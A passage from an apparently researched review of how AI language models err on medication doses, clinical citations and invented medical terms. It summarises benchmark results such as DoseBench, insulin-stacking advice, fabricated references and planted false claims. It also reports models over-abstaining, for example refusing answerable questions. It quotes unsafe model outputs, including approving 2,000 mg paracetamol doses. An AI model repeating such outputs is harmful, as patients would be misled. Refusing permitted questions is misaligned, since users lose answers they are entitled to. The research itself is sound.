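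A calculator can't choose the right number from a patient's notes, so a correct calculation based on last year's kidney result can still produce a dose that doesn't match the patient. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) found that its improved method reduced errors from choosing or inventing the wrong formula by 77.5%, but reduced errors from taking the wrong value from the notes by only 21.3%. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) likewise reports that models often fail on the original benchmark even when told which calculator to use, though many of that benchmark's reference answers were wrong.

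Another approach is to make the model follow a hospital's written rules. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* tested this in a simulation, using a protocol for the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus. The model followed the protocol closely, and refining its instructions greatly reduced significant errors. Such a system should rarely invent a dose, but its doses will suit the patient only as well as the protocol does.

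### Whether to take another painkiller

Members of the public ask simpler questions, about drugs whose dosing rules are printed on the packet. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit posts. Two annotators labelled each question. In 74 the packet permits the dose described, in 114 it prohibits the dose, and the other 42 lacked a fact needed to decide or called for clinical judgement. Eight models answered every question five times, and each model was scored on the most common of its five answers.

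One Reddit user asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. The American label for Extra Strength Tylenol, a paracetamol brand, allows 1,000 mg every six hours and 3,000 mg in 24 hours.

| Check | Proposed | Label | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single dose | 2,000 mg | 1,000 mg at most | Fails |
| Gap between doses | About 12 hours | 6 hours at least | Passes |
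| Total in 24 hours | 4,000 mg | 3,000 mg at most | Fails |

The Regular Strength label gives the same result, with limits of 650 mg per dose and 3,250 mg a day. GPT-4o-mini approved the dose, with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10. Its explanation correctly cited 4,000 mg a day as the general maximum for paracetamol but did not address the size of the single dose.

The models' accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%. A program that answered "no" to every question would have scored 49.6%. The models differed far more in how often they approved prohibited doses, from 14.0% of the time to 60.5%. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini were about equally accurate, at 53.0% and 54.3%, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 14.0% of the prohibited doses and GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2%.

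The researchers then tried two kinds of help. A checklist reminded the model to check strength, earlier doses, timing, the 24-hour total and missing information. A fact sheet supplied the label's rules. These are the results for GPT-5.6-terra, the newest model tested:

| Help given | Correct overall | Prohibited doses approved | Unclear cases recognised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
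| Checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Fact sheet | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

The checklist made every model approve fewer prohibited doses, partly by making it abstain. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved none, but its accuracy fell to 30.9% because it kept replying that it lacked information when the question contained enough. The fact sheet raised accuracy for all eight models but made six of them worse at detecting missing information, perhaps because definite rules encourage definite answers. Giving models both the checklist and the fact sheet was a reasonable compromise for most of them.

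The higher error rates are weak evidence about leading products, because five of the eight models were small open ones with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two more were "mini" versions. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.4-mini with their step-by-step reasoning turned off. Exceeding the label's limit isn't always dangerous. The 3,000 mg limit for Extra Strength Tylenol is below the general limit of 4,000 mg, and doctors sometimes prescribe more ibuprofen than the limit on the packet. Kousar and colleagues measured whether models can apply a printed rule, and a model that can't do this reliably for paracetamol is unlikely to do it for drugs with more complicated rules.

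### Stopping blood thinners before an injection near the spine

Models with the same accuracy can also err in opposite directions. A patient who takes an anticoagulant has to stop it before an epidural or spinal anaesthetic, because bleeding inside the spinal canal can cause permanent paralysis. But a long interruption raises the risk of a clot or stroke. The right interval depends on the drug, the dose, the patient's kidney function and the procedure. The American Society of Regional Anesthesia revised its guideline on these intervals in 2025.

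Willson, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 in March 2026 when to stop and restart the drug for 25 made-up patients. ChatGPT matched the guideline in 64% of 50 graded answers and Gemini in 62%. ChatGPT's times were dangerously short in 20% of answers and never too long, while Gemini's were dangerously short in 12% and too long in 22%. The difference in dangerous answers could easily be chance, but the difference in over-cautious ones is unlikely to be.

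ChatGPT also gave no specific time in 16% of answers, against 4% for Gemini. The study calls these omissions, though they are closer to abstentions. Among the answers that gave a specific time, ChatGPT's were more often right (32 of 42, or 76%, against 31 of 48, or 65%, for Gemini) but also more often dangerous (10 of 42, or 24%, against 6 of 48, or 12.5%). A hospital that cares mainly about bleeding should probably prefer Gemini's pattern of errors, although neither model is good enough to use without checking the guideline.

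Before the test, the investigators asked both models whether they knew the 2025 guideline. More than a third of each model's answers still failed to match it.

### Insulin that is still working

Parents of a child with type 1 diabetes often have to decide whether to give extra insulin for a high blood glucose reading. Fast-acting insulin keeps lowering glucose for several hours, so they must allow for any that is still active. Suppose one unit lowers a child's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the reading is 300 and the target is 150. The correction would normally be three units, but if two units from lunch are still working and the food has already been absorbed, the child needs only one more. Giving three, a mistake doctors call insulin stacking, would lower the child's glucose to about 50, which is dangerously low.

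Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, wrote 120 questions in which a parent gives a child's blood glucose reading, between 250 and 400 mg/dL, and asks what to do now. They counted an answer as a potential safety failure if it advised an immediate insulin dose without adequately warning about insulin already active. Failure rates ranged from 34.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, which the team tested on 50 of the questions. Claude's chat interface failed on 58% of the same 50. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded the answers, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of a human who checked 200 of them.

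Adding a few words to the question greatly reduced failures. When the parent mentioned that the child was on a basal-bolus regimen (long-acting insulin plus doses at meals), no model tested this way failed more than 38.3% of the time. When the parent mentioned a recent dose or meal, failures almost disappeared. The models could therefore apply the relevant knowledge when the question prompted it, which is the pattern of failed recall described in the previous section. This is a problem for families because a parent who remembers to mention the last dose is already thinking about stacking.

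Whether these answers are hallucinations is debatable. Advice to give a correction dose now may contain no false statements. The missing warning is not an omission in the sense used for clinical notes, because the parent never mentioned an earlier dose for the model to leave out. Asgari and colleagues' test doesn't really apply, because there is no transcript to check the advice against. Under the harm-based definition, the advice would probably count as a hallucination, because it is unsupported and could alter a clinical decision.

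There is good reason to count this assumption as a hallucination. The advice is safe only if little or no insulin is still active, and the model had no grounds for assuming that. An AI scribe that wrote "no insulin since breakfast" on the same evidence would have fabricated it. But a reviewer can check a fabricated sentence against the source and delete it, whereas here the model needs to ask when the child last had insulin. It therefore seems better to report unsafe assumptions separately than to include them in a hallucination rate. Healey and colleagues measured advice, not injuries. Unsafe advice might not lead to injury, because many families have a care plan that limits how often they may give a correction, and some use pumps that track active insulin.

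### Models against pharmacists

The evidence so far compares models with guidelines or expert panels. Models can look much better when compared with working pharmacists. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, built RxBench, a prescription-review test drawn from Chinese textbooks for clinical pharmacists. It covers 14 kinds of prescription error, including a wrong dose, frequency or duration. They gave 100 of the questions to models released up to mid-2025 and to 27 hospital pharmacists, who had two hours and no reference books.

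On the 51 questions with a single correct option, Grok-4 scored 94.1%, the three most senior pharmacists averaged 90.2%, and the most junior group averaged 83.3%. Only ten questions had several correct options. The best model got 80% of these entirely right, and the pharmacists between 20% and 23%. The 39 short-answer cases, in which the candidate reads a prescription and says what is wrong with it, come closest to a pharmacist's job. Everyone did badly on them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.431 out of 1, and the senior groups scored about 0.32.

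This is evidence that models have some competence with medicines. It doesn't conflict with Hambrick and colleagues' results, because reviewing a prescription is easier for a language model than producing a dose. The conditions also favoured the models. The test was closed-book and covered everything from cancer drugs to traditional Chinese medicine, whereas pharmacists at work look things up and tend to specialise. Textbook cases are also tidier than real ones, and a model may have seen some of them in training.

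Models did less well in other comparisons. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* used questions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition and found that five models were good at spotting a wrong dosage form or route, but missed many errors in prescriptions for children and cancer patients. Doses for both groups often depend on weight or body surface area, so a reviewer has to do calculations to check them. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, four tools checked 60 prescriptions for children in two languages. Their accuracy ranged from 53.3% to 93.3%, and all four were right in both languages on only 23 prescriptions. A hospital might run two models and have a pharmacist review the prescriptions on which they disagree, though the models will sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

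### Real medication records

Almost all these tests use vignettes, which are short cases written for the test. The writer decides which facts matter and usually supplies them, so a vignette can't show whether a model would find the one important result in a long record or notice that an entry is out of date. It also can't show how often clinicians ask such questions, how they word them, or whether they look up the dose afterwards. Many studies use deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates don't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

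In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) asked an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to find medication problems in the coded records of 277 patients and propose a remedy. The patients were from north-west England, where each patient had about 1,000 recorded events on average. An experienced clinician who reviewed the output judged that 206 patients had a problem that needed action. The model flagged all of them, along with 12 of the other 71. But it identified every issue correctly and proposed the right action, or rightly proposed none, for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

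The researchers found 178 separate failures. Only 25 were factual errors, such as the claim that Monomil XL, a heart drug, contained an opioid. The other 153 were failures of context, a ratio of about six to one. The model acted before it had enough information, applied guidelines without regard to a patient's frailty, misread British prescribing habits, or chose a sensible goal and an unsafe way to reach it. Several cases concerned doses:

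- A woman took ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model called this a duplicate and advised stopping the smaller one, which would have cut her dose by a third.
- A pregnant woman's record listed venlafaxine 225 mg once a day and 150 mg twice a day. The model correctly added these up to 525 mg and advised stopping both. In fact the first prescription had replaced the second, as the record said.
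- A man of 68 took apixaban 5 mg twice a day. The model advised a lower dose because of his kidney result, although the guideline also requires an age over 80 or a weight under 60 kg.
- A woman took perindopril tablets of 2 mg and 4 mg. The model advised a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist.

The model's instructions had included the point that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate. Stating such a rule once in a long prompt is evidently not enough.

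The six-to-one ratio depends on how the researchers sorted the failures. They classified the perindopril case as misread prescribing habits, although it includes an invented tablet. They classified the apixaban case as an overly rigid use of a threshold, but someone else might call it a factual error about the guideline. Moving a few cases would not reverse the finding, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' audit. Like the audit's figure, though, the ratio may not hold for questions asked without a patient record. The records also held no free-text notes, so some of the context the model failed to consider was unavailable. In those cases, the correct response was to request the missing information.

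A single clinician did the grading while looking at the model's answers, which probably made agreement more likely, so the perfect detection rate deserves some suspicion. On the other hand, the model was prompted to be decisive and had no access to a drug reference, which could have made it look worse than it was. Its output was also unstable, as in the kidney study. When the team ran each case ten times, results were highly consistent for only 14.2% of patients.

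A clinician also estimated how much harm each failure would have caused if someone had followed the wrong advice without checking it. The estimate was no harm for 48.3% of the failures, mild harm for 43.5% and moderate harm for 7.5%. One failure could have caused severe harm. The model told a 76-year-old woman with heart failure to stop verapamil immediately, without finding out that she took it to control her heart rate. The model was right that verapamil is unsafe in heart failure, but she needed a safer replacement, and probably a specialist's advice, before she stopped.

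## Invented and misused citations

A doctor who doubts an AI tool's answer can look up the source it cites, but this only helps if the source exists and supports the answer. A bad citation may be worse than none, because a doctor who sees a journal's name beside a dose may decide not to check it.

### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose a doctor asks whether a woman with rheumatoid arthritis should stop methotrexate before a hip replacement. The tool replies that she should stop it two weeks before and cites a paper. (This case is made up too.)

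| Failure | In this case | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reference does not exist | Nobody wrote the paper | Search for the title in several databases |
| The details are wrong | The paper exists, but the year is wrong and the identifier belongs to another paper | Open the identifier and compare title, authors, journal and year |
| The source does not support the claim | The paper found that patients could safely keep taking the drug | Read the relevant passage |
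| The source is retracted or outdated | The journal withdrew the paper, or a newer guideline replaced it | Look at the journal's page, a retraction database and the current guideline |

*Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, a guide to verifying AI output, warns that failing to find a source on the first check doesn't prove that the source is invented. Wrong details in a citation are usually the least serious error, because a reader can often still find the paper. Checking for a retraction is quick, but the reader has to think of doing it.

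The third failure is the hardest to notice because the link opens a real paper on the right subject. The reader has to find the passage, which may be behind a paywall, and judge whether it covers this drug, this operation and this kind of patient. The same guide lists six possible verdicts, among them "supported with qualification" and "extrapolatory", and no database lookup can determine which one applies. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a source can support a claim and still be wrong for the purpose, for example because its study population was different.

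### References that do not exist

Early chatbots often invented references. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, gave three models the inclusion criteria of 11 published reviews and asked for matching papers. GPT-4 hallucinated 28.6% of its references, GPT-3.5 39.6%, and Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, 91.4%. A reference counted as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so the figures may include real papers cited with wrong details.

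In August and September 2024, 13 medical librarians asked six tools for articles on two subjects, then repeatedly asked for more. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of references that the librarians could not match to any source. Most of the tools were free versions that are now long out of date.

| Tool | Invented, counting repeats | Invented, counting each reference once |
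| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 70.6% | 81.2% |
| Gemini | 63.4% | 71.6% |
| Copilot | 41.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude | 26.8% | 39.7% |
| Perplexity | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| OpenEvidence | 0% | 0% |

The second column is higher because the tools repeatedly cited the same real papers but usually invented a new reference each time. A reference that reappears when someone repeats the question is therefore more likely to be real. This is a weak test, though, because Perplexity also repeated invented references, with only three different ones among its ten.

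Two tests from March 2026 distinguish invented references from real ones with wrong details. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models, with web search off, for recent papers on ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) left search on and asked about broken bones that pierce the skin.

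| Model | References | Not found | Real, but with wrong details | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, no search | 100 | 8% | 15% | 77% |
| GPT-5.3, no search | 100 | 27% | 42% | 31% |
| Grok-4, no search | 100 | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| ChatGPT-5.3, search on | 45 | 33% | 42% | 24% |

Surprisingly, ChatGPT-5.3 did no better with search on. Part of the explanation is that Kutluay and Kondil's "not found" group includes books and guidelines, which may exist but aren't PubMed articles. They also ran only one session, and switching search on doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The order of the questions may also matter. They first asked how to treat the injury, then asked for three references for each of the 15 topics in the answer, so the model had to find support for things it had already written. Eight of its 11 correct references were to the same review article. Counting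 each source once, only 4 of 36 were fully correct.

Seifi and Seyfi found that models invented more references on topics with less research. The models invented 15 of 30 references on monitoring several brain measurements at once, which lacks large trials, but only 2 of 30 on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, which has several. This roughly fits the idea that models fabricate most where their training data are sparse. But each model was tested only once on each topic, and Grok-4 invented 0% of its references on one topic and 90% on two others, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

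A missing identifier is a useful warning that a reference may be invented. In the same test, 54.1% of the invented references had neither a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) nor a PubMed number, compared with 26.0% of the rest. Most of the remaining invented references had wrong or broken identifiers, but the raters recorded three as working.

Models with search available did better in other tests. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, asked ChatGPT-5 and three literature-search tools for lists of up to ten cardiology papers and found no invented references. They then asked ChatGPT-5 for between 11 and 22 papers per topic, limited to certain types of study, and it invented 10 references (17%). Models may be more likely to invent references when asked for more papers than they can find.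 *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine models on surgical information. Five of them, including ChatGPT-5 Think and Gemini 2.5 Flash, invented no references, but Grok 3 invented 34% of its references.

All these rates measure whether a reference exists and has the right details. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 49.34% of the model's references on orthopaedic guidelines were fully correct. It treats this figure as an upper bound on their reliability, since a correctly cited paper may be irrelevant to the claim.

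### Real sources that do not support the claim

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu, Daniel Ho and James Zou at Stanford University built a system called SourceCheckup to measure support directly. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2025, and the team had described the preprint a year earlier in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). The system works as follows:

1. It generates medical questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts on Reddit's r/AskDocs forum.
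2. The model under test answers each question and lists its sources.
3. The system splits the answer into single statements.
4. GPT-4 compares each statement with the sources. A statement passes if at least one source in the same answer supports it, and an answer passes only if all its statements do.

The preprint covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statement and source. GPT-4 with web search did best. Its links worked, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in the sources it gave, and nearly half its answers contained at least one such statement. The four models without search often gave links that didn't work, and only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported.

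More than half of the answers from GPT-4 with search were fully supported. If unsupported statements occurred at random, at a rate of 30%, only about 12% of six-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7^6). Unless its answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have clustered in some of them, so a doctor who finds one has reason to distrust the rest of the answer.

Patients fared worst. Only 30% of the answers to questions based on Reddit posts were fully supported, even with search.

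In one of the team's examples, GPT-4 wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but the paper it cited had found no support for that assumption. In the other, GPT-4 recommended starting at 360 joules with a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but the source discussed only biphasic machines, which send it both ways. That advice may well have been right, since resuscitation guidelines have long recommended 360 joules for monophasic machines. SourceCheckup measures only whether the cited sources support a claim, so some of the 30% it counted as unsupported may be true.

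Using GPT-4 as the judge seems reasonable, because it agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. Their disagreements also show how much judgement the task involves. The models tested are obsolete and their successors probably do better, but a model can fail this way while citing real sources, so checking that every reference exists can't rule it out.

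### Clinical search tools

OpenEvidence is a search tool for clinicians that retrieves medical literature and writes an answer with citations. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, reports that, according to the company, over 40% of American physicians consult the tool daily.

OpenEvidence appears to have largely eliminated invented references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references it gave in reply to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. Given the sample size, the true fabrication rate is probably below about 0.06% for questions of this kind.

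Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references supported the answers, and there are signs that some don't. The review of 11 studies also found no fabricated references, but it found errors of interpretation in answers with accurate citations. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence about drug treatment and found that it summarised some sources inaccurately, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a health librarians' association.

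Doctors nevertheless rate OpenEvidence's sources highly. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which tool had produced each answer. Doctors had typed the questions into OpenEvidence in June 2026. On source quality, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 38.8 percentage points, its largest lead on any of the five measures.

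This is weak evidence that the sources support the answers. Physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations, so they must have judged source quality from whatever the text mentioned. Results were similar for physicians who saw the citations, but the median time per comparison was 127 seconds, which is hardly enough to read two answers and rate them on five scales, let alone open the papers. Physicians also barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify, with a score of 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenEvidence ran the survey, although outside researchers analysed it. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation.

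### Invented references in published papers

Invented references also get into journals. Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, was polishing a paper with an AI app when the app inserted one. The reference passed several rounds of review before an editor noticed it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

Topaz and colleagues then looked for others in 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026. *The Lancet* published their letter in May 2026, and beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces their description of the method:

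1. They extracted 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed number.
2. Software compared each reference with the PubMed record for its number and flagged mismatches.
3. Further filters, including the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed harmless discrepancies such as shortened titles.
4. The system searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of them had it, and as an ordinary error if it existed under another number.

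The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Fabricated references are still rare, at about one in 24,000 of those checked. Ordinary mistakes are far more common, with errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals, according to the letter's estimate quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

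Three independent reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms. The team did not measure how many fabrications the system missed. It could have missed many, because the audit excluded references without a PubMed number, and more than half of the invented references in Seifi and Seyfi's test had no identifier. Publishers may add numbers later, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) mentions a much larger estimate from *Nature*, that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI.

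The audit can't prove that AI wrote any particular reference. Practical Neurology lists other causes the team considered, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts). In one surgical journal, for example, the same two authors were at the centre of 11 papers with 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects. The main evidence for AI is timing. The rate was flat throughout 2023 and rose sharply from mid-2024. The team argues that this is about when AI-assisted papers would have begun to appear, since publication takes 100 to 200 days. That fits if many authors took up chatbots around the end of 2023, but if they did so when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the rise should have started about a year earlier. AI is still the most likely explanation for much of the increase, but the audit doesn't show how much. It also doesn't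 measure clinical tools, so "one in 277" is not the chance that a chatbot will give a doctor a false reference.

### How a false citation could reach a patient

None of this work followed a false citation all the way to a patient's treatment, but researchers have observed some of the steps.

Invented citations can harm patients most directly by persuading a clinician. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes a trial in which well-written abstracts convinced acute care doctors to act on fabricated findings. Because this was an experiment, it is a plausible inference, but still an inference, that doctors do the same with real patients.

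Invented references can also affect patient care more slowly, through reviews and guidelines. The audit observed the first step, in which invented references appear in published papers. In a Columbia Nursing press release, *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz said that other papers already cite some of the false references and that some appear in systematic reviews, which gather the evidence on a question, but the release gives no count. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types, but reviews tend to have longer reference lists, which might explain the difference.

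Topaz warned that invented citations could pass from reviews into guidelines, but this was not a finding of the audit. Guidelines do cite other kinds of bad source. A study presented at the Peer Review Congress found 398 cases in which a guideline cited a paper that had already been retracted. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports on an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, which found that guidelines and policy documents often cite them.

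An invented reference seems less likely than a retracted or fraudulent paper to change a recommendation. A guideline panel needs results to weigh a trial, and a paper that doesn't exist has none. A fraudulent paper has a methods section and tables of numbers that the panel can use in its calculations. An invented reference is more likely to survive in a background paragraph, where nobody needs to look it up.

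The third route is through another model. Chatbots have described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real after fake papers about it appeared online, so a model can pick up a falsehood from something that looks like a publication. It is still an inference that the same can happen with an invented reference inside a genuine article. A search tool might retrieve the article, repeat a claim that rests on the invented reference, and cite the article. The citation would pass every check in the table of failures, because the article exists and does make the claim. A reader would find the problem only by looking up the reference in the article.

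## Tests with invented drugs, diseases and findings

Researchers score a model's doses or references against a guideline, an expert panel or a database search, any of which can be wrong or incomplete. They can avoid this problem by asking about something that doesn't exist. If a question mentions an invented blood test, anything a model writes about the test's purpose or normal range is false, and no expert has to judge the answer. The method is most useful in fields where experts disagree. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) applies it to orthodontic questions and cites an earlier comparison of chatbots in which the three orthodontists who set the standard agreed with one another only moderately.

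### What a planted falsehood measures

Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, invented a blood test called serum neurostatin, HealthDay reports. Suppose a doctor types that a patient's serum neurostatin is high and asks what might cause it. A model passes if it says that it doesn't recognise the test, and fails if it explains what a high level means. A model could describe every genuine blood test correctly and still fail by treating the doctor's question as sound, so the design isolates whether a model questions its input.

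Failure rates in these tests are far higher than in ordinary use because every test question contains a false detail. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of doctors' real questions contained such a detail. A model that elaborated on two-thirds of these details would fail 67% of the test questions but make this error in only about 1.3% of its answers to doctors.

### Made-up terms in patient cases

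In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 300 invented cases, each containing one made-up term. The models often supplied confident detail about these terms. One answer described the made-up "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

The researchers then added one line to the prompt, warning that the information might be inaccurate. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues later ran a similar test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025).

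| Model | Elaborated, no warning | Elaborated, with warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5, tested later | 65% | 7.67% |

Hallucination rates for the six models ranged from 50% to 82%. The paper's abstract gives this as the range across all prompts, but it can't include results from prompts with the warning, which lowered GPT-4o's rate to 23%. The models hallucinated slightly more often on short cases than on longer ones with the same medical content.

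The researchers also tried setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and at zero a model should always pick the most likely next word. This made no significant difference, so the errors were not mainly due to chance. An explanation is apparently a likely continuation of a question about serum neurostatin, whether or not the test exists.

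GPT-5 usually elaborated on an invented term, and did worse than GPT-4o, unless the prompt warned of a possible mistake. With the warning, it usually avoided elaborating and did much better than GPT-4o. Similarly, Healey and colleagues found that models allowed for an earlier insulin dose mainly when the parent mentioned one.

These figures don't measure the possible drawbacks of the warning, which looks like an easy remedy. Every case contained a fabrication, so a program that objected to everything would have scored 0%, the best possible result. A hospital would also need to know how often a warned model casts doubt on genuine tests and rare diseases, because doctors will soon ignore a tool that does this every day.

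### False advice in discharge notes and Reddit posts

In February 2026 the Mount Sinai group published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* lists the three kinds of text the team used: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors.

That press release gives totals of nine models and over a million prompts, while the *Lancet* summary in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The study's design supports the larger number of prompts. The team reworded each of about 158,000 neutral prompts in ten ways and asked two questions about every version, including the original, which makes nearly 3.5 million.

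In this test, unlike the earlier one, the researchers told the models to look for mistakes. In a typical prompt, according to Science-Based Medicine, they asked the model to review a recommendation and indicate whether anything in it was medically incorrect. HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that models still accepted the false claim in 31.7% of the neutral prompts. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes but only 8.9% for Reddit posts, and was also low for the short cases.

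Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. A plausible reason is that most advice in genuine discharge notes is standard, so a false line in the same clipped style resembles a lot of sound text. Reddit myths are written in a chatty style that models may have learned to associate with dubious claims.

However, wording alone can't explain the gap between notes and Reddit posts, because the two contained different false claims. Science-Based Medicine describes the claims as the same, but doctors made up the advice in the notes, whereas the Reddit myths were already in circulation. A model's training data may well include many debunkings of a popular myth but nothing about advice that a doctor invented for the study.

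The ten rewordings better isolate the effect of presentation because they kept the claim the same and added only a common kind of bad argument. Saying that many people supported the advice cut acceptance to 11.9%, perhaps because such phrases often accompany misinformation. Acceptance rose only slightly, to 35%, when a senior clinician was said to endorse the advice, and to 34% when the text warned of serious consequences if the patient ignored it. Adding an endorsement changes a claim less than rewriting it as a hospital note does, but these small effects suggest that a good part of the 37-point gap came from the claims themselves.

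GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, accepted 63.6%. Models adapted for medicine did consistently worse than general ones, as they had in Kim and colleagues' tests. Size may again explain some of the difference, since models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Dennstädt points out in *Medical False Statements* that one medical model, MediPhi, accepted 0% only because it refused to answer almost everything.

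GPT-4o's 10.6% is much lower than its 53% on made-up terms. The false items were different, so the comparison is rough, but both the gap and the effect of the warning fit a pattern in which models find more errors when asked to look for them.

Software that summarises hospital notes often has no such instruction. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. A summary that repeated it would be faithful to the note, but Girish Nadkarni, who co-led the study, told HCPLive that the advice could be fatal if a patient drank milk instead of going to an emergency department.

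In a commentary described in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, Cambridge psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko suggest that future work could train models on false health claims while explicitly instructing them to produce misinformation. The models should then be more likely to reject such claims when told to be helpful.

### Invented drugs

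In *Drug or Pokémon?*, Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed whether language models can tell fabricated drugs from real ones. Many drug names follow rules. For example, a name ending in "-olol" usually belongs to a beta blocker, a type of heart drug. Anyone who knows the rule can make a reasonable guess about what an unfamiliar drug does, but only if the drug exists.

*What's in a Name?* (2026) examines how models use this shortcut. In one prompt, models choose among four descriptions of an invented drug: a definition that fits the name's ending, "non-existent drug", and two distractors. Two annotators checked 70 answers in which models had treated an invented drug as real. In 22 answers, every claim was true of some real drug. Another 33 mixed such claims with fabricated ones, and the other 15 contained no claims traceable to a real drug. Models commonly treated the invented name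 as another name for a real drug and transferred that drug's properties to it.

The 70 answers were all failures, so they don't show how often models fail, but they illustrate why a reader might miss the problem. If a nurse misspells a drug's name and the model substitutes a similar drug without saying so, the answer may give a real dose of the wrong drug. A search for that dose could then seem to confirm the answer.

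A model told to reject every name it doesn't recognise would also reject real drugs approved after its training, because it can't distinguish them from invented ones without looking them up in a current list.

### A disease planted on the internet

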